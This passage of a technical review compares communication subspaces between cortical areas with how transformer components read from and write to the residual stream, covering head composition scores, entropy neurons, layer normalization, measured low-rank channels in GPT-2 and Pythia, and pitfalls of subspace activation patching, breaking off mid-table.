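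The same approach could measure the rank. Experimenters could stimulate 20 different patterns and record the target's average response to each as one row of a table. The rank of that table, after allowing for noise, is the number of dimensions through which the patterns affect the target. The stimulation would have to be about as strong as natural fluctuations. The analysis would have to focus on the earliest response, because connections within the source can soon turn a private pattern into a predictive one.

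The equipment to run such a test in mice already exists. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (Abdeladim, Jagadisan et al., 2026) describes a microscope that uses shaped laser light to activate selected neurons while it images thousands of others across several areas. In one experiment, the researchers activated groups of 3 to 20 cells in LM. A decoder that used only neurons outside LM identified which of two groups they had activated in 65 per cent of trials, where chance is 50 per cent, so different patterns of activity in LM had distinguishable effects in other areas.

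In another experiment, Abdeladim and colleagues activated V1 neurons that prefer the same grating orientation. A decoder trained on responses to real gratings identified that orientation from activity in higher areas alone in 27.1 per cent of trials, a small but statistically significant increase over the 25 per cent expected by chance. The researchers did not fit a communication subspace or select patterns based on whether they lay inside or outside one.

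Abdeladim and colleagues also activated groups in V1 and LM together. They examined cells that LM stimulation modulated and for which the separate effects added up to an increase. Of these cells, 91 per cent responded less to the joint stimulation than that sum. The paper presents this as a demonstration, not a firm biological result. The linear definition of a private dimension requires the joint effect of two patterns to equal the sum of their separate effects, and if the result holds up, this may not be the case.

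*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* comes closest to comparing two kinds of source pattern. It examines how mice represent illusory contours, which are edges that an image suggests but doesn't contain. One group of V1 neurons responded to the illusory bar as a whole, and another responded to the segments that suggest it. The researchers activated each group without showing an image, then used a decoder trained on visual responses to test whether other neurons' activity resembled the response to the corresponding image.

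| Neurons activated in V1 | Median accuracy in other V1 neurons | Median accuracy in higher visual areas |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the illusory bar | 0.372 (above chance) | 0.275 (not significantly above chance) |
| Respond to the segments | 0.228 (not above chance) | 0.278 (significantly above chance) |

Chance is 0.25. The paper concludes that the first group reinforces the representation within V1 while the second sends information forward, which resembles the distinction between private and predictive activity. The results within V1 support a difference between the groups, but the results in higher areas barely do, because the medians there are almost identical. In those areas, the test for the segment group was significant (p = 0.046, 22 sets of neurons) and the test for the other group, which had only 11 sets, was not, but this doesn't show that the two effects differ.

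The comparison also used different cells for the two kinds of activity, chosen by their visual responses. A test of the communication subspace would choose cells by the fitted weights and include combinations of the same projecting cells. In Abdeladim and colleagues' tests, the response to a light spot extended over 23 to 38 micrometres sideways and 35 to 77 in depth, enough to affect neighbouring cells and spoil a pattern that relies on exact cancellation. Their imaging, at 3 to 4.5 frames per second, was too slow to separate direct effects from those that pass through a third area.

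Semedo made the original recordings in monkeys, where electrical stimulation is the more established tool. *Control of cortical population activity with patterned microstimulation* (2026) describes a system that sends random sequences of pulses through several electrodes in the macaque prefrontal cortex and records the responses. It uses the responses to learn which population states stimulation can reach, then calculates weak pulse sequences that steer the activity towards a chosen state. With a second array in a connected area, this system could provide the comparison if the reachable states include both private and predictive patterns.

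## How transformer components read from and write to the residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformer components as communicating by reading from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adding to it. Later research builds on this account. With a copy of a transformer's weights, researchers can calculate which patterns one component passes to another, whereas in the cortex they have to estimate this from recordings.

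### From text to the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still often study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position.

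The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network with 3,072 artificial neurons. Heads move information from one token's vector to another's, while the MLP works on each token's vector separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "sharp", which heads can link to physical form in the phrase "the bridge's sharp lines" and to intellectual argument in a text about a debate.

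Every component adds its output to the stream, so the vector at any point in the model is a plain sum:

x = token embedding + position embedding + outputs of all earlier components

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

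The stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Only the directions that components read and write matter, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. If we rotated the stream and every matrix that interacts with it, the model would behave as before.

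### What one attention head reads and writes

An attention head calculates three short vectors from the stream vector x at each position, called the query, the key and the value:

q = W_Qᵀx, k = W_Kᵀx, v = W_Vᵀx

In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices is 768 × 64, so each short vector has 64 numbers, which is the head width. The head scores how much a token attends to an earlier one by taking the dot product of the later token's query and the earlier token's key. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights that sum to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, and a fourth matrix, W_O, converts the average back into 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream.

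The queries and keys therefore determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves. Elhage and colleagues make this explicit by multiplying the matrices in pairs:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / 8, with W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_Vᵀ

Here i is the attending token, j is the token it attends to, A_ij is the attention weight, and 8 is the square root of the head width. If we record the attention weights and hold them fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream.

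Suppose the stream has four dimensions and the head has a width of 1. Its value matrix reads the direction (1, 1, 0, 0), and its output matrix writes (0, 0, 2, 0). Two earlier tokens have the stream vectors (3, 1, 0, 5) and (1, 1, 0, 0), so their values are 4 and 2. With attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the weighted average is 3.5, and the head adds (0, 0, 7, 0) to the current token's vector. If the first token's vector were (4, 0, 0, 9), its value would still be 4.

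W_OV is a 768 × 768 matrix, but only 64 numbers determine its output. It is the product of two thin matrices, like the W = UVᵀ that defines a communication subspace, so its rank is at most 64. W_QK has the same rank limit for the same reason. The columns of W_V span the head's read subspace for values, and the columns of W_O span its write subspace.

Each of an attention head's query, key and value matrices reads at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so at least 704 dimensions have no effect on its output. The three matrices can read different directions, but together they cover at most 192 dimensions. The remaining dimensions, at least 576, affect neither where the head attends nor what information it moves.

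This low rank comes from the model's design, so it is present before training. Training can determine which 64 dimensions each matrix reads and how strongly.

### Why a whole layer leaves little unread

A direction that one head doesn't read is private only with respect to that head, just as a V1 pattern can be private with respect to V2 and still affect V4. The value matrices of twelve heads of width 64 can together read 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions if their read subspaces don't overlap. The heads' 24 query and key matrices can read any dimensions that the value matrices miss.

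The MLP reads still more. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, treats each MLP neuron as a reader and writer of rank one:

a = rᵀx, output = g(a)w

Each neuron reads the stream along one direction, r, applies a nonlinear function g to the result, and writes along another direction, w. A layer has 3,072 neurons, and the stream has 768 dimensions. If at least 768 of the read directions are linearly independent, no direction in the stream is orthogonal to all of them, so a change along any direction alters the input to at least one neuron.

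Weights can still be so small that a direction has almost no effect on a component. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) argues that an exact null space is too brittle a concept for learned matrices, so it keeps the directions that account for most of a matrix's strength and treats the rest as an approximate null space. A stream coordinate then gets a score between 0, if it lies outside the approximate null space, and 1, if it lies entirely within it.

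Small weights can still matter, however. According to *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), Hsu and colleagues removed the weakest 10 per cent of the singular values in each layer of the language model BERT. This reduced its performance on a sentence-comparison task as much as removing the second-strongest 10 per cent did.

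An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. These neurons can't all have orthogonal write directions, so a component that reads one signal also picks up a little of many others.

### Query, key and value composition

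One head can affect a later one only if the later head reads some of what the earlier head wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and distinguish three types, depending on which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output.

The types follow from the formula for the attention score. We can split each stream vector into the earlier head's output, h, and everything else, e. The later head's score, before division by 8, is then

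(e_i + h_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + h_j) = e_iᵀW_QK e_j + e_iᵀW_QK h_j + h_iᵀW_QK e_j + h_iᵀW_QK h_j

The first term doesn't involve the earlier head. In the second, the earlier head affects the key of the token that receives attention (key composition). In the third, it affects the query of the attending token (query composition). The last term combines both. Wang proves that its normalised strength can't exceed that of either key or query composition alone, so it needs no separate score. Value composition doesn't appear here because it changes what the later head moves, not where it attends.

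Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, study an example of each type in GPT-2 small.

| Type | Part of the later head that the earlier head affects | Earlier head | Later head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | The key of the token that receives attention | Previous-token head | Induction head |
| Query | The query of the attending token | Inhibition head | Mover head |
| Value | The information that the later head moves | Duplicate-token head | Inhibition head |

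The last two rows belong to one circuit. In a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has already occurred, and an inhibition head moves this information to the end of the sentence. There, the information changes the query of a mover head, which copies names. The mover head then attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

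If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this with pairs of items and labels in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). The model had two layers with one head each, no MLPs, and a vocabulary of 32 tokens.

The first head attends from each token to the one before it. At B, it copies A into a subspace separate from B's own embedding. When A appears again, the second head compares it with what that subspace holds at every earlier position. The match is at B, so the head attends to B and copies B's embedding into a third subspace, which the output layer reads.

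This mechanism needs the separate subspace because, if the second head compared A with the tokens' own embeddings, it would find the earlier A and copy that instead of B. Muşat and colleagues found only four subspaces in use. One holds the original embeddings, two hold the outputs of the two heads, and the fourth holds anything that the second head copies from the first head's output.

Value composition makes two heads act as one, and Elhage and colleagues call the pair a virtual attention head. If the first head moves information from token 1 to token 2, and the second moves it from token 2 to token 3, the combined matrix is the second head's W_OV times the first's. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

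### The composition score

The composition score measures how well a writer's output directions match a reader's input directions. For a writer with matrix W and a reader with matrix R, it is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two heads, W is the earlier head's W_OV. R is the later head's W_QK for key composition, the transpose of W_QK for query composition, and W_OV for value composition. Wang applies the same formula to neurons, embeddings and the unembedding, and calls the result the coupling coefficient.

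For key composition, the reading matrix is W_QK rather than W_K alone, because a key direction has no effect if no query ever matches it. A score based on W_K would count in full a direction that W_QK gives almost no weight.

Wang shows that the squared score is a weighted average:

C² = Σ p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

The reader has several orthogonal input directions, and p_k is the share of the reader's squared strength on direction k. The share of the writer's squared strength on output direction l is q_l, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. Suppose a reader has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 on two input directions. A writer with a single output direction scores √0.9 ≈ 0.95 if that direction matches the first, and √0.1 ≈ 0.32 if it matches the second.

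The score is 0 if the two subspaces are orthogonal, and reaches 1 only if both matrices have rank 1 and share a direction. Two heads that use the same 64 dimensions with equal strength score 1/√64 = 0.125. A low score therefore doesn't mean the subspaces differ, and scores for components of different rank are hard to compare directly.

The chance level of C is about 0.036 for every pair. The squared cosines between one direction and 768 orthogonal axes sum to 1, so for a random orientation each is 1/768 on average. Since C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, its expected value is also 1/768, however strong or weak the individual directions are, and the square root of 1/768 is about 0.036.

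The spread of scores around this level does depend on the type of component. Under Wang's variance formula, two randomly oriented heads, each with 64 equally strong directions, would score between 0.035 and 0.037 about 95 per cent of the time. Two randomly oriented neurons would often score anywhere between 0 and 0.07, so a score of 0.05 would be common for them but very unlikely for the heads. Real heads have directions of unequal strength, which widens their range.

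The order of the matrices also matters. The code for Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of the scores mistakenly moved a factor from one end of the product to the other. This preserves the product's eigenvalues but not its size, so the diagram showed something narrower than composition. The corrected version showed more composition between heads.

The score is computed from the weights alone, so it reflects which channels exist but not how much a model uses them on a given text. Merullo and colleagues also found that in GPT-2 small the score was too noisy to identify heads they knew to interact, unless they first split the matrices into single directions.

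### Layer normalization and unread directions

The account so far treats reading as linear, but GPT-2's components read a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalization transforms the vector x as follows:

LN(x) = γ(x − m)/σ + β

Here m is the mean of the vector's 768 entries and σ is their standard deviation. γ and β are learned lists of numbers that rescale and shift each entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are fixed linear steps, so researchers can fold them into the reading matrices, and the shift β becomes a constant added to those matrices' output. Only the division by σ remains, and σ depends on the whole vector.

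Adding the same number to all 768 entries of the residual stream vector changes neither x − m nor σ, so no component of GPT-2 can respond to it. A change in any other direction can affect σ, and therefore a component's input, even if the component gives that direction no weight.

Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions, and the final readout uses the first two as logits for two tokens and ignores the third. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that normalization divides the vector by its length and that the readout multiplies the result by 15.

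| Stream vector | Length | Logits | Probability of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0) | 5 | 12 and 9 | 95% |
| (4, 3, 12) | 13 | 4.6 and 3.5 | 76% |

The component that wrote the 12 reduced the model's confidence without changing which token is more likely, even though the readout cannot read the 12.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that some neurons work this way. Earlier research had found neurons in GPT-2's last MLP that had large output weights but hardly affected any logit relative to the other logits. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so useless ones should shrink. Researchers call these entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over tokens.

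Stolfo and colleagues analysed the unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small, which maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits. Its singular values fall almost to zero for the last dozen or so directions, although a matrix of this shape could use all 768. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these weak directions, which form an approximate null space.

To test whether these neurons act through the normalization, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting σ change and once holding it fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions changed the model's loss by similar amounts. For six entropy neurons, holding σ fixed removed much, and sometimes most, of the effect. They found entropy neurons in models from five families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

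Entropy neurons seem to act as a hedge against confident errors. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 small can predict the next token very confidently. Preventing one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average during the repeat lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 per cent. The neuron normally raises the loss slightly when the model is right, but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

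Entropy neurons act partly by rescaling the logits. *The Smallest Singular Directions* estimates that this accounts for about 80 per cent of their effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, but only about 40 per cent in the Pythia models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tests prompts that conflict with what a model learned in training. Disabling entropy neurons switched the model's answer between the prompt's information and the learned information more often than disabling random neurons did. Multiplying all logits by the same factor can't change their order, so this effect probably also involves something else, such as the neurons' small direct effects on the logits.

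A stronger test is to remove the rescaling. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced σ with a fixed number in one part of GPT-2 at a time, retraining the model briefly after each step. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals. In GPT-2 Medium, disabling the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss of the original model but had no effect on the model without rescaling. The retraining may explain part of this difference, because disabling the neurons also had less effect in a control model that was retrained for the same amount but kept the rescaling. The model without rescaling was also overconfident, as we would expect if the neurons had stopped working, although Baroni and colleagues suspect additional causes.

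Rescaling also occurs before every attention layer and MLP, so each component affects almost every later one through σ, even if their subspaces are orthogonal. This influence only strengthens or weakens everything a reader receives by the same factor. Wang notes that it therefore doesn't change the ranking of a reader's inputs, though it makes the strength of a chain of several components depend on the text. The influence can still be considerable. When Baroni and colleagues calculated how each head in GPT-2 small directly affects the logit of the correct token, ignoring changes in σ led to an average error of about half the size of that head's effect.

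When a component writes to a direction that the unembedding ignores, later components may still read it. The last MLP is an exception, because only the unembedding comes after it. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding reads most weakly in LLaMA-2 models. These "dark" directions make up 256 of the stream's 5,120 dimensions in the 13-billion-parameter model.

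An early MLP in that model writes a very large vector at the first token, almost entirely along dark directions. A head's attention weights have to sum to 1, so it must attend somewhere even when it has nothing relevant to move. The large vector draws this spare attention to the first token, where it does little harm because the unembedding barely reads what the heads copy from it.

Cancedda tested this by changing the dark part of the stream at different positions. Removing it at only the first token made the model's predictions much worse, but swapping it between texts at all the other positions did not do comparable damage. Removing a quarter of the stream's directions about a third of the way through the model, while keeping the dark ones, raised the average loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

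## Measured low-rank channels in trained transformers

Each attention head in GPT-2 small is 64 dimensions wide, so two heads could exchange information through up to 64 dimensions of the residual stream. The architecture doesn't determine how many of these dimensions a trained model uses. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found channels of only one or two dimensions between certain heads.

### Splitting heads into rank-1 parts

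Merullo and colleagues studied the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, whose heads earlier research had identified. Because the composition scores of whole heads were too noisy to pick out the known pairs, they used singular value decomposition to write each head's matrix as a sum of 64 parts:

W_OV = s1 u1 v1ᵀ + s2 u2 v2ᵀ + … + s64 u64 v64ᵀ

Each part has rank 1. It reads the stream along one direction, v, multiplies the result by a strength, s, and writes it along another direction, u.

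Scoring the parts separately revealed the known connections. In one inhibition head, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's link to the mover head. Each of the other three inhibition heads also had one dominant part. The duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two parts.

To test whether GPT-2 small uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues set the strength of one of a head's 64 parts to zero and left the others unchanged. They measured the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Removing the part with the highest composition score lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 per cent in three of the four inhibition heads and had little effect in the fourth.

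These effects are modest partly because several heads contribute to the same signal. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-matching part of every inhibition head and removed the rest, the inhibition score fell from 0.7 to about 0.3. When they kept each head's strongest part instead, the score fell to 0.04. A handful of directions therefore accounts for almost half of the effect, and they are not the directions the heads write to most strongly.

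To test what the signal represents, Merullo and colleagues next replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along a single direction u and varied its length and sign. They used 200 sentences, half with the correct name first and half with it second. Pushing the output one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and pushing it the other way made it avoid the second. This happened whatever the names were, so the channel carries a name's position rather than its identity.

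A choice between two positions needs only one dimension, so the low rank may reflect how little information this task requires. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer model with an eight-dimensional residual stream and two heads of width four. It was trained on a symbolic version of the task with six names and solved all 60 possible sequences. One head mainly wrote the sum of the two names' directions and the other mainly wrote their difference, so the wrong name roughly cancelled.

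Merullo and colleagues found no dominant part for key composition in the example they tested, a previous-token head and an induction head. This is likely because an induction head has to know which of 50,257 tokens came before each position, and one or two dimensions could hardly distinguish so many. In the small induction model that Muşat and colleagues trained, the tokens' own embeddings index the subspaces that carry token identity, so each subspace can have many dimensions.

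Merullo and colleagues also found an inhibition channel in Pythia-160m, a model similar in size to GPT-2 small. There too, an inhibition head affects a mover head mainly through one part. But a high score doesn't guarantee a clear effect. They used the scores to find a previously unstudied head in GPT-2 small that seemed strongly connected to the mover head, but adding that head's output direction to the stream shifted the mover head's attention only slightly on average, and inconsistently across texts.

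### Recalling an item from a list

The inhibition channel needs more than one dimension when there are more than two items to distinguish. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a list-recall task. The first sentence of each prompt names several objects to buy, the second names all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small tends to choose the last object in the list, and its accuracy falls as lists get longer.

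Varying a single part of one inhibition head could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object. Merullo and colleagues therefore combined three parts, which span a three-dimensional subspace. They tried every combination of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 (9,261 points) and recorded which object the mover head attended to most at each point.

The objects occupied separate regions of the subspace, arranged by their position in the list. Each added object took up a new wedge between the regions for the first and last objects. At about nine or ten objects, the wedges became narrow and began to fragment.

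Merullo and colleagues then set the three values by hand to a point in the region for the correct object. For lists of three, accuracy rose from 64 to 86 per cent. For lists of eight, it rose to about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with lists of four. This shows that the rest of the model can use a good position signal, but not that the model could produce one, because the researchers supplied the position of the answer.

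They suggest that crowding in this subspace explains why long lists are hard. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because the unmodified model fails on 36 per cent of three-item lists, for which the regions are still large. On short lists, the model seems to fail mainly because it doesn't reach the right region. Larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, lose accuracy more slowly as lists grow, but whether they use a similar subspace is unknown.

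### Scoring every pair of components

Merullo and colleagues started from heads whose functions were already known. In August 2026, Wang instead scored every possible pair of writer and reader, including heads, neurons, embeddings and the unembedding, in seven models. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia. The number of pairs ranged from 630 million in GPT-2 small to more than 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B.

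Wang compared each pair of heads with a chance baseline in which their subspaces had the same strengths but random orientations. Averaged over the three types of composition, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs in each model differed from chance by more than two standard deviations, compared with about 5 per cent in randomly initialised models. The table gives the share of pairs above and below chance in three of the models.

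| Model | Key composition, above / below | Query composition, above / below | Value composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Pairs that score below chance avoid each other, meaning the later head reads less of what the earlier head writes than it would with a random orientation. In value composition, avoiding pairs outnumber coupled pairs in all seven models, and Wang leaves the reason open. Avoidance develops during training. After the first 1,000 steps of training Pythia-160m, 61 per cent of pairs were coupled for key composition and none avoided each other. Avoiding pairs appeared over the next 3,000 steps and became more common until training ended.

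These percentages show that training orients the heads' subspaces relative to each other, but they don't measure how many dimensions are involved. A pair's score can also be many standard deviations from chance and still be low. Among the coupled pairs for key composition in GPT-2 small, the median was 16 standard deviations above chance. For two heads with 64 equally strong directions each, that would mean a score of 0.042, compared with 0.036 by chance. The difference is larger for real heads, whose directions vary more in strength.

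Wang therefore used a stricter standard to select connections, comparing each one with others of the same type and the same distance between layers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections between heads passed. The selected connections divided most of the heads into five groups. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads.

Wang tested this group on copying. The model reads a sequence of 128 random tokens twice in a row. It can't predict the tokens the first time but can copy them the second, so the fall in average loss from the first block to the second measures copying. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, measured in nats. In GPT-2 small, the average loss falls from about 12.6 to 0.2 nats.

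Fixing the outputs of the 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7 per cent of this gain, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for random sets of heads matched by layer. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent, so the scores had also identified other heads that support copying, without any data on what the heads do. The evidence is weaker in some larger models, where the groups are less specific. In Pythia-2.8B, for example, the corresponding group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads.

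The scores for Pythia's queries and keys also need some caution because Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues considered these scores impossible to calculate cleanly in such models for this reason. Wang's formula leaves the rotation out, so at most distances it describes the link between two heads only approximately. The rotation doesn't affect value composition.

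Each neuron reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so a link between two neurons is always one-dimensional. Wang found 2,066 pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small for which the cosine between the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction had an absolute value of at least 0.5, where none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between the activities of the two neurons in these pairs was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so at least some of these links seem to be in use.

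### Deleting two dimensions from the stream

Wang also looked for directions that many heads share. The method pools the read and write matrices of all heads with the embedding and unembedding matrices, then finds the ten directions with the largest total coupling. Of these, it keeps the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Wang chose them this way because induction depends on knowing which token followed which. In GPT-2, the two directions can be found from the weights alone. Pythia has no position embedding matrix, so Wang estimated its position signals from activity on random text.

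To delete the two directions, Wang projected them out of the stream at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. If the columns of V are the two directions, the stream vector x becomes

x − VVᵀx

The deletion removed 82 to 96 per cent of copying in six models. The table compares it with deleting two dimensions chosen in four other ways. The first number in each cell is the share of copying removed, to the nearest per cent, and the second is the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

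| Model | Wang's two dimensions | Two dominant dimensions | Two coordinates with the largest activity | Two main position dimensions | Two random dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92%, +1.6 | 87%, +7.0 | 58%, +4.2 | 31%, +0.4 | 0%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 83%, +3.4 | 89%, +7.7 | 71%, +5.1 | 2%, +0.1 | 1%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 82%, +1.3 | 87%, +3.4 | −19%, +1.8 | 2%, +0.0 | 0%, +0.0 |
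| Pythia-160m | 96%, +8.1 | 42%, +3.8 | 35%, +2.4 | 32%, +4.2 | 3%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86%, +9.7 | 78%, +7.2 | 84%, +6.9 | 88%, +6.5 | 0%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 90%, +8.6 | 85%, +8.2 | 37%, +8.4 | 68%, +9.3 | 0%, +0.0 |

The seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, is missing because deleting two random dimensions already removed 60 to 98 per cent of its copying.

The results are most convincing for GPT-2 small and GPT-2 Large, where the deletion removed most of the copying while ordinary loss rose by 1.6 and 1.3 nats, respectively. Even the smaller rise is substantial, since it divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 3.7. In GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, deleting Wang's dimensions removed slightly less copying than deleting the dominant dimensions, but it raised ordinary loss less than half as much.

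In the Pythia models, the deletion raised ordinary loss by 8 to 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so these models could hardly predict text after the deletion. The drop in copying is therefore weak evidence that the two dimensions have a special role in copying. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the two main position dimensions reduced copying slightly more and raised ordinary loss less.

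The random control matches the number of deleted dimensions but not the amount of deleted activity. Two random directions contain very little of the stream's activity, while directions that many heads write to may contain a lot. The dominant dimensions are a better control for activity, but in Pythia-6.9B they are partly aligned with Wang's dimensions. A direction in one plane has a cosine of 0.83 with a direction in the other.

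These deletions show that the model needs the two dimensions to copy, but not that it could copy with only those two. The model also has to carry the identity of the token it copies, which almost certainly takes many more dimensions.

### Whole layers and whole tasks

Narrow channels between particular heads are compatible with high-dimensional output from a layer as a whole, since different heads can use different directions. A different group, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured this in models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They collected 10 million output vectors from each kind of layer and calculated the effective rank from the singular values σ1, σ2 and so on:

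effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k), where p_k = σ_k / Σσ

The effective rank is n if n directions are equally strong and the rest are zero. For the outputs of attention layers, the effective rank was about 60 per cent of the stream's width, compared with about 90 per cent for the outputs of MLPs and for the stream itself. The heads of a layer leave some of the stream's dimensions unfilled partly because their output matrices write to overlapping subspaces, although together they could fill every dimension.

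They also removed the output of a middle attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B and restored it one dimension at a time, strongest first. Restoring 39.1 per cent of the dimensions recovered more than 99 per cent of the lost performance. For the MLP, the same recovery took 95.3 per cent. The attention layer therefore uses clearly fewer dimensions than the 4,096 the architecture allows, but still about 1,600.

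*Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports low stable ranks for the queries, keys and values in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Queries and keys generally had slightly lower stable ranks than values.

The two results are hard to compare because stable rank depends strongly on the largest singular value. Suppose one direction has a singular value of 10 and 99 others have a singular value of 1. The effective rank is 88, the participation ratio is 3.9 and the stable rank is 2.0. Each measure could be right for some purpose, so calling activity "low-dimensional" means little without naming the measure.

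Another approach is to count the dimensions that matter for a particular kind of information. According to Wang's account of Tang and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, about 70 dimensions of the residual stream in Llama-3-8B carry most of the causal effect of in-context task information, which is what the model has picked up about the task from the examples in its prompt. Seventy dimensions are less than 2 per cent of the stream, but far more than Merullo and colleagues found for the choice between two names. This subspace is defined by a task rather than by a pair of components, so many heads and neurons might read it.

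Researchers can also identify a subspace by intervention and then use the weights to see which heads read it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) does this by projecting the heads' query and value matrices onto the subspaces it identified. It finds that mainly the heads in later layers align with the subspace containing the answer.

### When a patch opens an inactive path

Several of these results depend on changing activity along a chosen direction and observing the model's output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a change can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

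Their criticism concerns activation patching, in which researchers run a model on one input and insert activity recorded on another. In the version for subspaces, they change only the position along a direction v of length 1. If h is the current activity and h′ the recorded activity, the patched activity is

h + (vᵀh′ − vᵀh)v

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem using a network with three hidden units. An input x produces hidden activity (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is always zero. Only the third unit passes the input on to the output.

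Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in activity from a run with an input of 5. Patching the third unit changes the hidden activity from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, changes the activity to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit's activity differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which is normally inactive. This direction therefore appears to carry the signal, although the signal passes through the third unit.

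Deletion can mislead in the same way. If the input is 4, deleting the direction (1, 1, 0) changes the activity from (4, 0, 4) to (2, −2, 4), and the output falls to 0. The direction appears necessary even though the network doesn't use it. An exact case like this is unlikely in Wang's experiment, because almost every direction in the residual stream is read by at least one component. A direction with large activity and very small reading weights could still have a similar effect.

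Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, in the task with two names. The MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. They optimised a direction in its 3,072 hidden neurons so that patching it would make the model choose the wrong name, then did the same for a direction in the residual stream after that layer. At least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's hidden activity have no effect on its output, so they removed the part of the MLP direction in this null space and repeated the patch. For the residual stream, they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the queries of three mover heads.

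The table shows the average reduction in the logit difference between the two names. At 100 per cent, the patch eliminates the difference, and above 100 per cent it reverses the sign. The last column shows the share of sentences for which the patched model predicted the wrong name.

| What the patch changes | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
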